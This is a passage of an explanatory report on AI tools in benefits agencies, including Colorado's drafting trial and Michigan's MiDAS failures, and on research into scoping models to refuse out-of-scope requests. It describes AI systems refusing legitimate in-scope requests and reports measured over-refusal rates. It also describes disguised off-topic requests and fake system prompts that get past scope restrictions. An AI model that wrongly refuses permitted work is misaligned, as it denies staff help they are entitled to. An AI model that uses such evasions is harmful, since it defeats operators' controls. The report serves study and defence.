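Six reviewers from the agency's quality-assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and chose the one they would rather send. They did not know who or what had written each draft. Some pairs included the questionnaire the agency had originally sent, or an unedited draft by the model. The reviewers made 1,598 comparisons in all.

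Adjudicators were 4 seconds faster on average with the tool (p = 0.8). If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 80% of the time. The tool seemed to speed up some claims that were already quick, but on complex ones, adjudicators used the time they had saved to edit the draft.

The average number of questions rose from 3.8 to 4.3 (p = 0.002). This could mean more thorough questionnaires or just more work for claimants. Adjudicators followed up on 87% of claims with or without the tool, so it did not lead them to question more people.

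| Drafts compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool, or without it | 750 | About equal | 0.37 |
| Adjudicator with the tool, or model alone | 202 | Strongly for the adjudicator with the tool | <0.001 |
| Model alone, or original questionnaire | 90 | 54% model, 31% original, 14% no preference | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator without the tool, or original questionnaire | 105 | 56% adjudicator, 26% original | 0.001 |

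Magesh and colleagues write that the model "significantly outperformed" the original questionnaires, but researchers don't normally call a result with a p-value of 0.1 significant. The result is also based on few comparisons, with about 49 preferences for the model and 28 for the originals. Adjudicators without the tool beat the original questionnaires by a similar margin, so the originals were not hard to beat.

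The paper also claims that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions. I don't think the trial supports this, because the reviewers preferred drafts written by adjudicators alone to drafts written by the model alone.

### The two adjudicators who improved

Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and the reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to unassisted ones (p < 0.001, 96 comparisons). Their drafts had been worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it.

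If this held for other people, the tool would make the system fairer. Whether someone gets benefits should not depend on which adjudicator handles the claim, and the tool would bring weaker drafts up to the standard of the rest, even if it never improved the best ones.

But the result comes from two people, whom the team selected based on a survey they answered after using the tool. The low p-value reflects how consistently reviewers preferred these two people's assisted drafts, so it is little help in estimating how many other adjudicators would benefit. Magesh and colleagues also suggest that the tool may help less experienced staff most. That is a reasonable guess, but the trial did not group adjudicators by experience.

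### Why people liked a tool that saved no time

All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only four thought it saved them time. A draft may make the task feel easier without making it quicker, because adjudicators no longer have to write questions from scratch but do have to check the drafted ones. People took part partly because they were interested in the project, so they probably viewed the tool more favourably than eight randomly chosen adjudicators would have.

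Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for a related puzzle, which is why a model that beat the original questionnaires did not help the people who used it. All three say that the unassisted drafts in the trial were unusually good:

- **The participants were better than average.** Managers helped to choose them, and the paper describes them as relatively experienced. The agency could check this by having reviewers compare questionnaires that these eight wrote before the trial with those of their colleagues. The two whose unassisted drafts were weak suggest that the group was not uniformly excellent.
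- **The conditions were better than usual.** Participants had no backlog to clear, and the trial's screen put all the relevant information in one place. If the screen was responsible, the agency could get much of the improvement by redesigning its software, with no model at all.
- **People took more care because they were in a trial.** Researchers call this a Hawthorne effect. It would probably fade over time, so comparing drafts from the first and last weeks would be a rough test.

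The 56% to 26% preference for unassisted trial drafts over the originals supports all three explanations equally, so the trial can't distinguish between them. They would explain why the tool had little left to improve, but not why the adjudicators were satisfied. Under any of them, the tool could still help tired staff with a long queue. Magesh and colleagues think this is likely, but only a trial during normal work could show it.

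The team also checked whether adjudicators trusted the model too much. Adjudicators used its draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost entirely rewrote it 1% of the time, and their edits generally improved it. These results are encouraging, but a harder test would plant a misleading question in some drafts and count how many the adjudicators failed to remove.

### What the trial did not test

Nobody received the questionnaires that the adjudicators wrote in the trial. Reviewers judged which draft looked better, but we do not know which would have got more useful answers from a claimant or an employer. We also do not know whether the tool would lead to fewer rounds of questions, more accurate decisions or fewer appeals. The trial covered only people who had quit, so its results may not apply to people fired for misconduct.

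The trial also did not include drafts from a model without fine-tuning. Llama-3 70B, with a good prompt and a few examples, might have done as well as the smaller model trained on 46,000 examples. The trial therefore does not show whether training on the agency's own claims was worthwhile, which an agency with a similar archive would most want to know. Llama 3 also dates from 2024, and drafts from a current open-weight model might need less editing.

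The team did not inspect the models' activations, although it could have rerun the model on a claim that led to a bad question and looked there for the cause. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, about Nevada's use of a hosted model in unemployment appeals, cites a Yale researcher's warning that officials might be unable to trace an error.

The team designed the environment to keep claimants' records inside the agency's systems, but did not report testing whether the fine-tuned model had memorised passages from claims.

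In July 2026, Stanford RegLab's *Arnold Ventures Features RegLab's Work in Colorado* still called the project a pilot. The project had already won a national award, which Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* attributes to the team's commitment to evaluation. Arnold Ventures, which funded the project, makes the tool sound more successful than it was. Its *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims* suggests that a tool that "speeds up unemployment decisions in Colorado" could help other states, but the trial measured drafting time, not the time taken to reach decisions, and found a difference of 4 seconds.

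### Michigan's false fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a software system called MiDAS identify fraud and impose penalties. An agency might now want to use a language model for that job, although MiDAS was not one.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. According to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator, or about 44,000 false findings in total.

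The widely cited error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered just over 20,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017). *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) is among the many accounts that give this figure.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The computer could often detect an overpayment from the records, but someone had to ask why it had happened, and Colorado's tool supports that work.

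The penalties led to seized wages and tax refunds, foreclosed homes and bankruptcies, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action. Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people had joined it by the time a judge gave final approval.

Michigan now has trained staff decide every fraud case. The 44% figure suggests that adding a person is not enough by itself, although investigators may have handled different kinds of cases from those the computer decided alone. Someone who starts from an accusation may look for reasons to confirm it. Colorado's adjudicators start from suggested questions, so a mistake by the model is more likely to waste a claimant's time than to make them lose their house. But a missing question can still lead to a wrong denial.

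Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies probably violate due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, if they adopt AI for benefits programs without evaluating it. They also found little rigorous evaluation of the chatbots that states already use. New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers.

### Nava's caseworker chatbot

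A chatbot from Nava, a company that builds software for public services, did better than Colorado's tool in a randomised trial. The chatbot answers questions about benefit rules from a set of approved documents and links to its sources. Chen, Esposito and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers hypothetical questions based on real experiences with clients (*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*). They estimate that seeing the chatbot's answers improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with larger gains on harder questions.

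The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. A question about eligibility rules often has a right answer in a manual that the caseworker has not memorised, whereas no manual lists the best questions to ask a nurse who quit. Colorado's adjudicators were also already good at writing such questions.

The chatbot's results in practice were less impressive. In a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County, about 65% used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time. Forty percent would recommend the chatbot, and its net promoter score (the share who would recommend it minus the share of detractors) was 11, which implies that about 29% were detractors. Evidence that it reduced caseworkers' burden was inconclusive.

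Chen and colleagues do not name the language model, so an agency cannot judge from their results how well an open-weight one would do. Nava's trial and Colorado's both measured performance as well as satisfaction, and in neither trial did satisfaction match performance. Colorado's adjudicators liked their tool, although it barely changed their results. Many of Nava's caseworkers were lukewarm about a tool that seemed to make them more accurate.

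### Benefits agencies in Europe

Several European benefits agencies use language models, but it is hard to tell which run open-weight models, and harder to find one that uses them on claims.

Germany's federal employment agency offers the clearest example of local use. Capgemini's *KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung* (2025) describes a pilot in which AI agents process tickets in the agency's ticketing system, using only locally run models, and a person approves each result. The paper mentions Llama, Mistral and Qwen as suitable models. The tickets are not benefit claims, and the account comes from a consultancy that sells such systems.

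The same agency also planned to use AI to review applications. heise online's *Federal Employment Agency plans to spend 19 million euros on AI* reports that it intended to buy a platform from the German company Aleph Alpha that can run on the agency's premises with open models. Staff would still make all decisions. By January 2026, the agency was using AI to recognise training and enrolment certificates in child-benefit applications and to extract details from employment contracts (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026). Its list of AI uses does not specify which language models it uses or where they run.

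Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, has the hardware to run its own models. The government's *Uppdrag till Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket att etablera en AI-verkstad* notes that Försäkringskassan and the tax agency, Skatteverket, have invested heavily in large-scale AI infrastructure, which other public bodies may share. Skatteverket's *Målet för AI-verkstaden* says that these bodies will be able to test models in controlled environments, with logging, before using them in casework.

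A model kept in-house can still make unfair decisions. Försäkringskassan suspended a machine-learning model that selected people for fraud investigations, after journalists reported that it was discriminatory and the data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

France's employment agency, France Travail, uses models from the French company Mistral on a much larger scale. All 55,000 advisers have had access to a Mistral-based writing assistant since the end of 2024, according to a video from its contractor Sopra Steria, *France Travail makes AI a new accelerator*. Advisers also use Mistral's models to summarise job seekers' histories (Mistral AI, *France Travail empowers job seekers with AI*, 2026). Mistral publishes the weights of only some of its models, so an agency that uses them may not be running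 open weights. For example, an agreement from the French Ministry of the Economy (2025) covers a separate government trial of Mistral's proprietary models on dedicated servers.

UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, has used hosted services. Under its temporary rules for 2025, staff could use generative AI only through Mistral's Le Chat. In May 2026 two members of parliament asked why UWV was replacing Le Chat with Microsoft's Copilot Chat (El Boujdaini and Neijenhuis, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). National policy is to promote open-source or European models, according to Digital Government's *Exploration of open and European language models in government* (2026). The Dutch government replied that the use of Copilot Chat was a small, temporary pilot and conceded that it did not involve an open or European model. The government will evaluate the results at the end of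 2026.

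## Training a model to refuse everything outside its job

Scoping aims to make a model refuse requests outside its job. An employee at University Hospital Bonn can ask the hospital's model for holiday tips, and a Colorado adjudicator could have typed any request into the tool's instruction box. Neither organisation trained its model to refuse such requests.

Scoping is close to the reverse of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse a small set of dangerous requests and answer the rest. A hospital that scopes a report-writing assistant permits a few tasks and forbids everything else, from tax advice to poetry. Developers can't write training examples for every kind of forbidden request, so the hard part is making the model refuse kinds that never appeared in its training.

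*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) is the main comparison of methods. The researchers, at IBM, applied each method to open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested the models on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

### Three rejection rates

The team used public datasets in ten categories, such as classifying film reviews, summarising news, continuing dialogues and solving maths problems. In each experiment, the model was supposed to keep answering requests in some categories (the accept set) and refuse those in others (the reject set). The team left the remaining categories out of training and used them to test how the model handled unfamiliar requests.

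Suppose a radiology department wants an assistant that only structures, corrects and summarises reports. It trains the model to reject recipes and tax questions, then also tests it on poems and programming. Here are four invented results:

| Invented model | Report work refused | Recipes and tax questions refused (seen in training) | Poems and programming refused (never seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changed by training | 0% | 5% | 4% |
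| Learned only its examples | 1% | 100% | 15% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned its job | 2% | 99% | 95% |

The department needs the first rate to catch the model that refuses everything and the last to catch the one that learned only its examples, since both would otherwise look perfect. With the middle rate, it can tell whether a model has barely changed and needs more training, or has learned only its examples and needs a wider range of them.

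Yunis and colleagues also scored the answers to accepted requests, because a scoped model isn't useful if it answers badly. They used accuracy for classification tasks. For the other tasks, they used word overlap with a reference answer, which they call a rough proxy.

### From a system prompt to a probe

The simplest method is a system prompt, an instruction that the software places before every request. IBM's prompt listed the accepted tasks and instructed the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." The researchers kept this prompt for all the other methods, so their results show what training adds to the prompt.

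The supervised fine-tuning examples pair each accepted request with a correct answer from the dataset and every rejected request with the same refusal sentence. IBM weighted the two halves of the training set equally and trained with LoRA.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one labelled better than the other. IBM chose a version called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one and penalises large departures from the model's original behaviour. For a summarisation assistant, when the request is for a summary, a real summary is the better answer and the refusal sentence is the worse one. When the request is for a poem, the refusal sentence is labelled better than a real poem.

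A probe can filter requests without changing the model. IBM averaged the model's activations over the request's tokens in each layer and joined the averages from all the layers. It then trained a small two-layer network to label the result "accept" or "reject". The language model writes an answer only if the probe accepts the request.

### How circuit breakers work

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the fifth method as a way to stop harmful answers. The method disrupts the internal computation that would lead to an answer, rather than teaching the model a refusal sentence.

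Let h(x) be the original model's activations for a request x at a few chosen layers, and h′(x) the activations of the model in training. IBM's version has two losses, which are quantities that training tries to make small:

Accepted requests: L_accept = ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖²

Rejected requests: L_reject = max(0, cos(h′(x), h(x)))

The first term is the squared distance between the new activations and the old ones, so minimising it preserves how the model processes accepted requests. The second uses the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations for rejected requests until they are at right angles to the originals. The max(0, …) keeps the term at zero beyond that point, so turning them further does not reduce the loss.

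The total loss is a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change during training. In Zou and colleagues' example schedule, the weight on the rejection loss falls from full to half, while the weight on the other loss rises from zero to half.

The later layers have never received activations like these, so the model tends to produce nonsense, often one token repeated. A radiologist who saw this would probably think the server had broken, so a hospital would want software that detects the nonsense and shows a polite refusal instead. IBM's detector, which looked for repeated patterns and words such as "cannot", missed one rejection in a hand-checked sample of 90 outputs.

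Circuit breakers worked well for their original purpose. Zou and colleagues report that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of attacks on Mistral 7B from 77% to 10%, with almost no loss on a benchmark of conversation quality.

### What IBM found

In one experiment, Mistral 7B had to accept six kinds of text task, such as summarising and writing stories, and reject maths and programming. Results were scored from 0 to 1.

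| Method | Answer quality | Accepted tasks refused | Seen reject tasks refused | Unseen tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Preference training | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Probe | – | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

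Another experiment swapped the sets, so that the model had to accept maths and programming and reject the six text tasks.

| Method | Answer quality | Accepted tasks refused | Seen reject tasks refused | Unseen tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Preference training | 0.23 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
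| Probe | – | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.14 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.27 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

A system prompt is not enough for these models. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate on unseen tasks from 0.42 to 0.79 when the accepted tasks were text tasks, and from 0.28 to 0.96 when they were maths and programming. But the 0.79 has a spread of ±0.23. Also, only two of the ten categories were left as unseen tasks (question answering and general requests, such as writing a recipe), and a hospital's staff would make far more varied requests.

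Like the system prompt, circuit breakers made the model refuse some requests it was meant to accept, and the number was exactly the same. This follows from the first loss, which preserves how the model handles those requests, including its mistakes.

Preference training deserves more attention than Yunis and colleagues give it. It almost never refused a request it was supposed to accept, and it beat the system prompt on unseen tasks both times. Its weakness is that it gave the lowest-quality answers of any method on the text tasks.

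### Why the variety of rejected examples matters

When the training examples rejected only maths and programming, the fine-tuned model refused 28% of unseen tasks, fewer than with the system prompt alone. This is probably because those examples fit "refuse maths and programming" as well as "refuse everything except text tasks", and nothing in the training favours the broader rule. Training with six kinds of rejected task makes the narrow rule harder to learn, and the model then refused 52%. The accepted tasks also changed, so the wider variety of rejected tasks may not explain all of the increase.

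The cleaner evidence comes from experiments that kept the accepted task fixed and added more kinds of rejected task. When the accepted task was classifying sentiment, circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning with few kinds of rejected task but much worse with many. Yunis and colleagues suggest this is because circuit breakers work by turning the activations for rejected requests at right angles to their original direction, which is hard to train for many different kinds of request at once.

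Fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's activations only near the end of the request, whereas circuit breakers changed them throughout. This may be why circuit breakers blocked more attempts to get round the restriction, such as inserting a fake system prompt or starting with a legitimate request. No method came close to stopping every attack.

Layering means fine-tuning a model first and then adding circuit breakers. On the text tasks, the layered model matched the answer quality of fine-tuning alone (0.46) and raised refusal of unseen tasks from 0.28 to 0.54, but circuit breakers alone reached 0.79. On maths and programming, the layered model refused 26% of the requests it should have accepted, which would be too many for use in a clinic.

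Circuit breakers are also hard to tune, because a small change in the number of training steps or the choice of layers can greatly alter the results. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning and probes unless the rejected examples lack variety. An operator can easily gather varied examples, since any public collection of general requests will include requests for poems, recipes and code, and most of the methods worked with as few as 128 examples.

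### Do newer models follow a system prompt better?

The IBM team tested models from 2023 and 2024 and first posted its results in October 2024. The peer-reviewed version that Yunis and colleagues published in March 2026 covers the same models. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison on current models, but a later study updates the result for system prompts.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models with system prompts written for 21 assistants, including a medical scheduler. The prompts are much more detailed than IBM's, with lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour and sample refusals. The team asked off-topic factual exam questions directly, then had another model disguise each one as part of the assistant's job. For example, the scheduler might be told that a booking form requires the answer to an algebra problem.

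| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Direct off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 99% | 80% | 36% |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 100% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 25% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (hosted) | 100% | 95% | 95% |

Qwen-3 235B, the model that Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc runs in Brussels, keeps to its job almost perfectly when people ask plainly. A hospital worried only about staff who wander off topic might need just a good prompt and a large model. That may not be enough if the model is smaller or if people deliberately disguise their requests.

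Mistral 24B has the best overall score in Lei and colleagues' main comparison, but it refuses more than a quarter of legitimate requests. The overall score combines acceptance and refusal into one number, so it doesn't show this rate separately. A hospital that chose a model by that score would learn about the problem only after the model refused its doctors' legitimate requests.

One simple fix is to add a sentence after the user's request, telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. This raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85% and barely affected its handling of legitimate ones. But it cut the acceptance of legitimate requests from 74% to 37% with Gemma-3 27B, and from 67% to 19% with Mistral 24B in Hindi. An operator would have to test the sentence on its own model, in every language its staff use.

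A model that answers one off-topic question also becomes more likely to answer others. When Llama 3.3 acted as a human-resources assistant, it refused nearly every direct off-topic question, but only 53% of them after it had answered a disguised one in the same conversation.

### Learning what normal requests look like

The trained methods all need examples of requests to reject, but *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, May 2026) describes a method that doesn't. The method uses sparse autoencoders to learn which features normally follow one another as a text passes through the model's layers, then flags texts that break the pattern. It does not change the model.

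1. **Find the features.** At each layer, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as about 16,000 features. The method averages them over the whole text, discards features that are active in almost everything and keeps the ten strongest.
2. **Count the transitions.** Using only in-domain texts, it counts how often feature i in one layer appears together with feature j in the next. From the counts it estimates p(j | i), the probability of j given i, with a small allowance for pairs that never occurred.
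3. **Score a new text.** It takes the average of −log p(j | i) over all pairs of active features and all layers. Common transitions give a low score and rare ones a high score.
4. **Reject above a threshold.**

Suppose that in radiology reports a feature for "lung" in one layer leads to a feature for "nodule" in the next about half the time. Each layer has ten active features that share the probability, so p is about 0.05 and −log p is about 3. A transition with a probability of 0.0001 would score about 9, so a request with many such transitions would stand out.

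Shaheen and Mendelson tested the method on two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024. The table gives the false rejection rate, which is the share of in-domain texts that the method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of out-of-domain texts. The comparison method fine-tunes a copy of the model on in-domain text and measures how much more probable each new text is under the copy than under the original.

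| In-domain text, and what to reject | Features, 2B model | Features, 9B model | Comparison, 2B | Comparison, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; short film reviews | 11% | 7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Newsgroup posts; long film reviews | 62% | 34% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Requests about music, books and films; weather and restaurant requests | 15% | 32% | 15% | 9% |
| One category of news; the other three | 3–51% | 31–59% | 67–80% | 70–79% |
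| 150 specific requests to a virtual assistant; anything else | 83% | 48% | 56% | 64% |

These rates are far too high for a clinic. The comparison method works much better when the two kinds of text are very different, though the feature method works better on news. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that, with the 150 specific requests, many different requests activate the same broad features, so the feature method cannot tell them apart.

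Some of the errors on news are reasonable. When business was the accepted category, the method let through technology stories about company earnings, such as one on the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss. An advantage of the method is that an operator can look up which features caused these errors, as the researchers did here.

The threshold for rejecting a request is also hard to set. A hospital with only in-domain text can choose what share of its own requests to reject wrongly, but it needs some out-of-domain requests to measure how many of them get through.

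### Scoping by task in medicine and benefits

A nurse who claims unemployment benefit after a back injury may write two paragraphs about her scans and painkillers. Handling her claim is still part of the benefits agency's job, although most of the words are medical. A hospital clerk might paste in a discharge letter and ask the model to turn it into a complaint to an insurer. This task differs from the hospital's normal work, although the text looks the same.

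A filter that recognises subject matter will tend to get both wrong. IBM's probe and the sparse-autoencoder method are probably the most prone to this, because they average over the whole text. If a doctor pastes a ten-page file and adds one line of instructions, nearly all of the average comes from the file.

Some evidence suggests that models can distinguish the task from the topic. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that models refuse content under some instructions but process the same content under others, and that the activations linked to refusal differ by task. IBM also restricted models to narrow tasks, such as summarising news but no other kind of text. All the trained methods rejected neighbouring tasks well when training included examples of them.

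An operator should therefore write its training examples in pairs that use the same patient's file, one with a request to summarise it and the other with an out-of-scope request. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests a similar idea on harmful and harmless political requests that closely resemble each other. Training on such examples cut wrongful refusals from 33% to 4%, but it also cut correct refusals from 92% to 88%. For a hospital, the large drop in wrongful refusals would usually justify the small drop in correct ones.

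To see why, suppose staff send 1,000 requests, of which 950 are in scope. At the rates IBM measured on text tasks, circuit breakers would stop about 40 of the 50 out-of-scope requests but also refuse 95 in-scope ones. Preference training would stop only 27 but refuse about 10 in-scope ones. If the out-of-scope requests are for holiday tips, answering them does the hospital almost no harm, while each wrongful refusal delays a doctor or leaves a question unanswered. Stopping out-of-scope requests matters more if people ask a summarising tool for drug doses, which nobody has tested it on.

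Scoping also adds to the refusals caused by the developer's safety training, and the rate of those refusals varies widely. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that this hosted model refused between 8% and 99% of questions on five of eight medical benchmarks, including nearly all cases of inherited metabolic disease in one of them. *HealMed* (2026) found explicit refusals in fewer than 0.5% of answers from each of four other hosted models, although GPT-4o refused 2% of questions in Zulu. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found an average refusal rate of 12% among 72 models given harmless instructions for a robotic health attendant. A hospital should measure refusals on its own requests before it adds any scoping, so that it can tell which refusals the scoping caused.

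An organisation can also reduce the harm from wrongful refusals. The software could let a doctor override a refusal and log the override, or it could pass the request to a general model on the same server. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest rerouting requests instead of rejecting them, and advise operators to set the threshold using typical requests and keep monitoring errors.

A model trained to refuse coding requests can usually still write code. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues warn in a forum post on scoping that people can often recover knowledge that fine-tuning was meant to make inaccessible. To stop a determined user, the operator would have to reduce the model's ability to do the task.

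## Reducing what a model can compute for a given request

Suppose someone asks a benefits agency's model which acid forms when sulphur trioxide dissolves in water. A model trained to refuse chemistry questions replies that it can't help, but its weights still contain the answer, and a well-disguised request may bring it out. If the model has instead lost the ability to do chemistry, it may answer as readily as before, but it will usually name the wrong acid.

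### How to tell refusal from inability

A model's reply alone does not show whether the model could have answered correctly. A model can refuse a question it could not have answered anyway, and a model instructed to be unhelpful can get easy questions wrong.

A tester can instead supply several possible answers and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the correct answer, "sulphuric acid", regularly gets the highest probability, the model can still do the chemistry, whatever it writes when asked. The tester needs to choose the wrong answers carefully, though. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology with four options per question. A model with no knowledge of the subject could therefore appear to have some.

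The tester can also train a probe on the model's activations. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) did this with Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They trained the model to judge whether the brackets in a string match, then told it to ignore the question and write a poem about the moon. The model's accuracy fell almost to chance, but a probe on its last layer's activations could still recover the right answer nearly as often as the model normally gave it. The model was still computing the answer, even though the instruction had changed its output.

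The most demanding test is further training. An ability that returns after very little of it was probably hidden all along.

### A privilege level for each request

Least privilege is the security principle that each user or program should get only the access it needs, as with the restricted containers in Bonn. Rauba and colleagues apply it to the computation inside a model. Their design, published in January 2026, starts with signals about a request, such as who sent it or how uncertain the model is about the answer. A rule called an allocator turns these signals into a privilege level, the number g. An enforcer then limits the model's weight matrices to level g while it handles that request. They aim to keep the average g as low as possible while reaching a chosen accuracy.

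A hospital could look up each user's role in its staff directory and give a billing clerk a low g and an oncologist the maximum. Both would use the same model on the same server, and g could change from one request to the next.

The enforcer works on a weight matrix W that the team has replaced with a product BA. LoRA also uses two matrices called B and A, but it adds their product to W, whereas here the product takes W's place. Let bᵢ be column i of B and aᵢ be row i of A. Multiplying the two gives a matrix of rank one, which means that all its outputs lie along a single direction. At level g, the model uses the first g of these terms:

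W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

At the maximum level, the sum includes every term. Lowering g drops terms from the end, so the model can do anything at a higher level that it can do at a lower one.

Here is an example small enough to check by hand. Let a₁ = (1, 1) and a₂ = (1, −1), and let b₁ and b₂ be the columns (2, 1) and (0, 1). Writing each matrix as its two rows:

- b₁a₁ has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1)
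- b₂a₂ has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1)
- W, their sum, has rows (2, 2) and (2, 0)

| Input | Output at g = 2 | Output at g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (8, 6) | (8, 4) |
| (1, 3) | (8, 2) | (8, 4) |

The row a₁ adds the two input numbers, so at g = 1 the layer maps the input (1, −1) to zero. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) differ only along that direction, so the layer now gives the same output for both. If the difference between an acid and a base lay along that direction, the layer could no longer pass it on.

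Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that reducing a single layer may not remove a capability entirely, since another layer might still provide it. Each layer in these models adds its output to its input, so information that one matrix drops can still reach later layers.

### Why the factors need retraining

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits any matrix into rank-one terms ordered from largest to smallest. Rauba and colleagues applied it to two downloaded models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and dropped the small terms. The models' predictions of ordinary text became very poor well before g was low. The developers had trained these models with every term present, so training had not concentrated the essential computation in the first few. Errors also build up, because each layer works on the output of the one before.

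The team therefore fine-tuned B and A on about a billion tokens of public text. Each training step measured the prediction error at the maximum level and at a lower level picked at random, then adjusted B and A to reduce both errors. The earliest terms are present at almost every level, so training concentrates the most useful computation in them. After training, the models predicted text almost as well at reduced levels as at full rank, with a gradual decline only at the lowest levels. A hospital could do this retraining without using patient records, but it would have to repeat it for each new model.

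### Five allocation rules

The first experiments used three artificial tasks: checking brackets, comparing the lengths of two strings, and finding a short sequence inside a longer one. On brackets, Pythia-1B scored 99% at its maximum level of 2,048 and 87% at level 128. Most of the drop came from long, deeply nested strings, and the model still got the easy ones right.

Rauba and colleagues then compared five allocation rules, with accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. One always uses the maximum level and another always uses the minimum. A third picks the lowest single level that reaches the target on practice data. The last two start at the minimum and raise g if the model is uncertain, one a step at a time and the other straight to the maximum. Uncertainty here is 1 minus the probability of the model's most likely answer. Each cell below gives the accuracy and the average g, averaged over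 the three targets.

| Rule | Brackets, Pythia-1B | Finding a sequence, Pythia-1B | Comparing lengths, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Brackets, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always maximum | 99%, g = 2,048 | 100%, g = 2,048 | 99%, g = 896 | 100%, g = 2,048 |
| Always minimum | 87%, g = 128 | 76%, g = 128 | 71%, g = 56 | 98%, g = 128 |
| One fixed level | 91%, g = 469 | 92%, g = 597 | 92%, g = 485 | 98%, g = 128 |
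| Step by step | 90%, g = 240 | 89%, g = 291 | 90%, g = 223 | 98%, g = 128 |
| Jump to maximum | 90%, g = 315 | 90%, g = 859 | 90%, g = 385 | 98%, g = 128 |

In the first three experiments, the step-by-step rule used about half the average level of the fixed rule, but it was one to three points less accurate and had to run the model several times on hard requests. The rules differ little at the 80% target, which Pythia-1B already beats on brackets at the minimum level. They differ more at 90% and 95%, where a fixed level has to be high enough for the hard strings. The averages do not show whether a rule met every target. The three targets average 88%, so a rule could score 90% overall and still miss the 95% target.

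This works for saving computation but is awkward for restricting users, because the last two rules grant more privilege when a question is hard. If a clerk asked a difficult chemistry question, the model would become uncertain and the rule would raise g. For each role, a hospital would need a ceiling on g that uncertainty could not override. Rauba and colleagues mention such ceilings, but their experiments used only signals from the request.

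The Llama column shows a different problem. The model still scored 98% at its minimum level, one-sixteenth of the maximum, so that level barely reduced what the model could do.

When Rauba and colleagues repeated the probe test at low levels, the accuracy of both the probe and Pythia-1B itself fell close to chance at g = 64 or below, so the model was probably no longer computing the answer. This is good evidence that the model was unable to answer, though a simple probe on the last layer could miss information stored elsewhere or in a more complicated form. But none of the five rules set g below 128 for Pythia-1B, and at 128 the model could still do most of the task.

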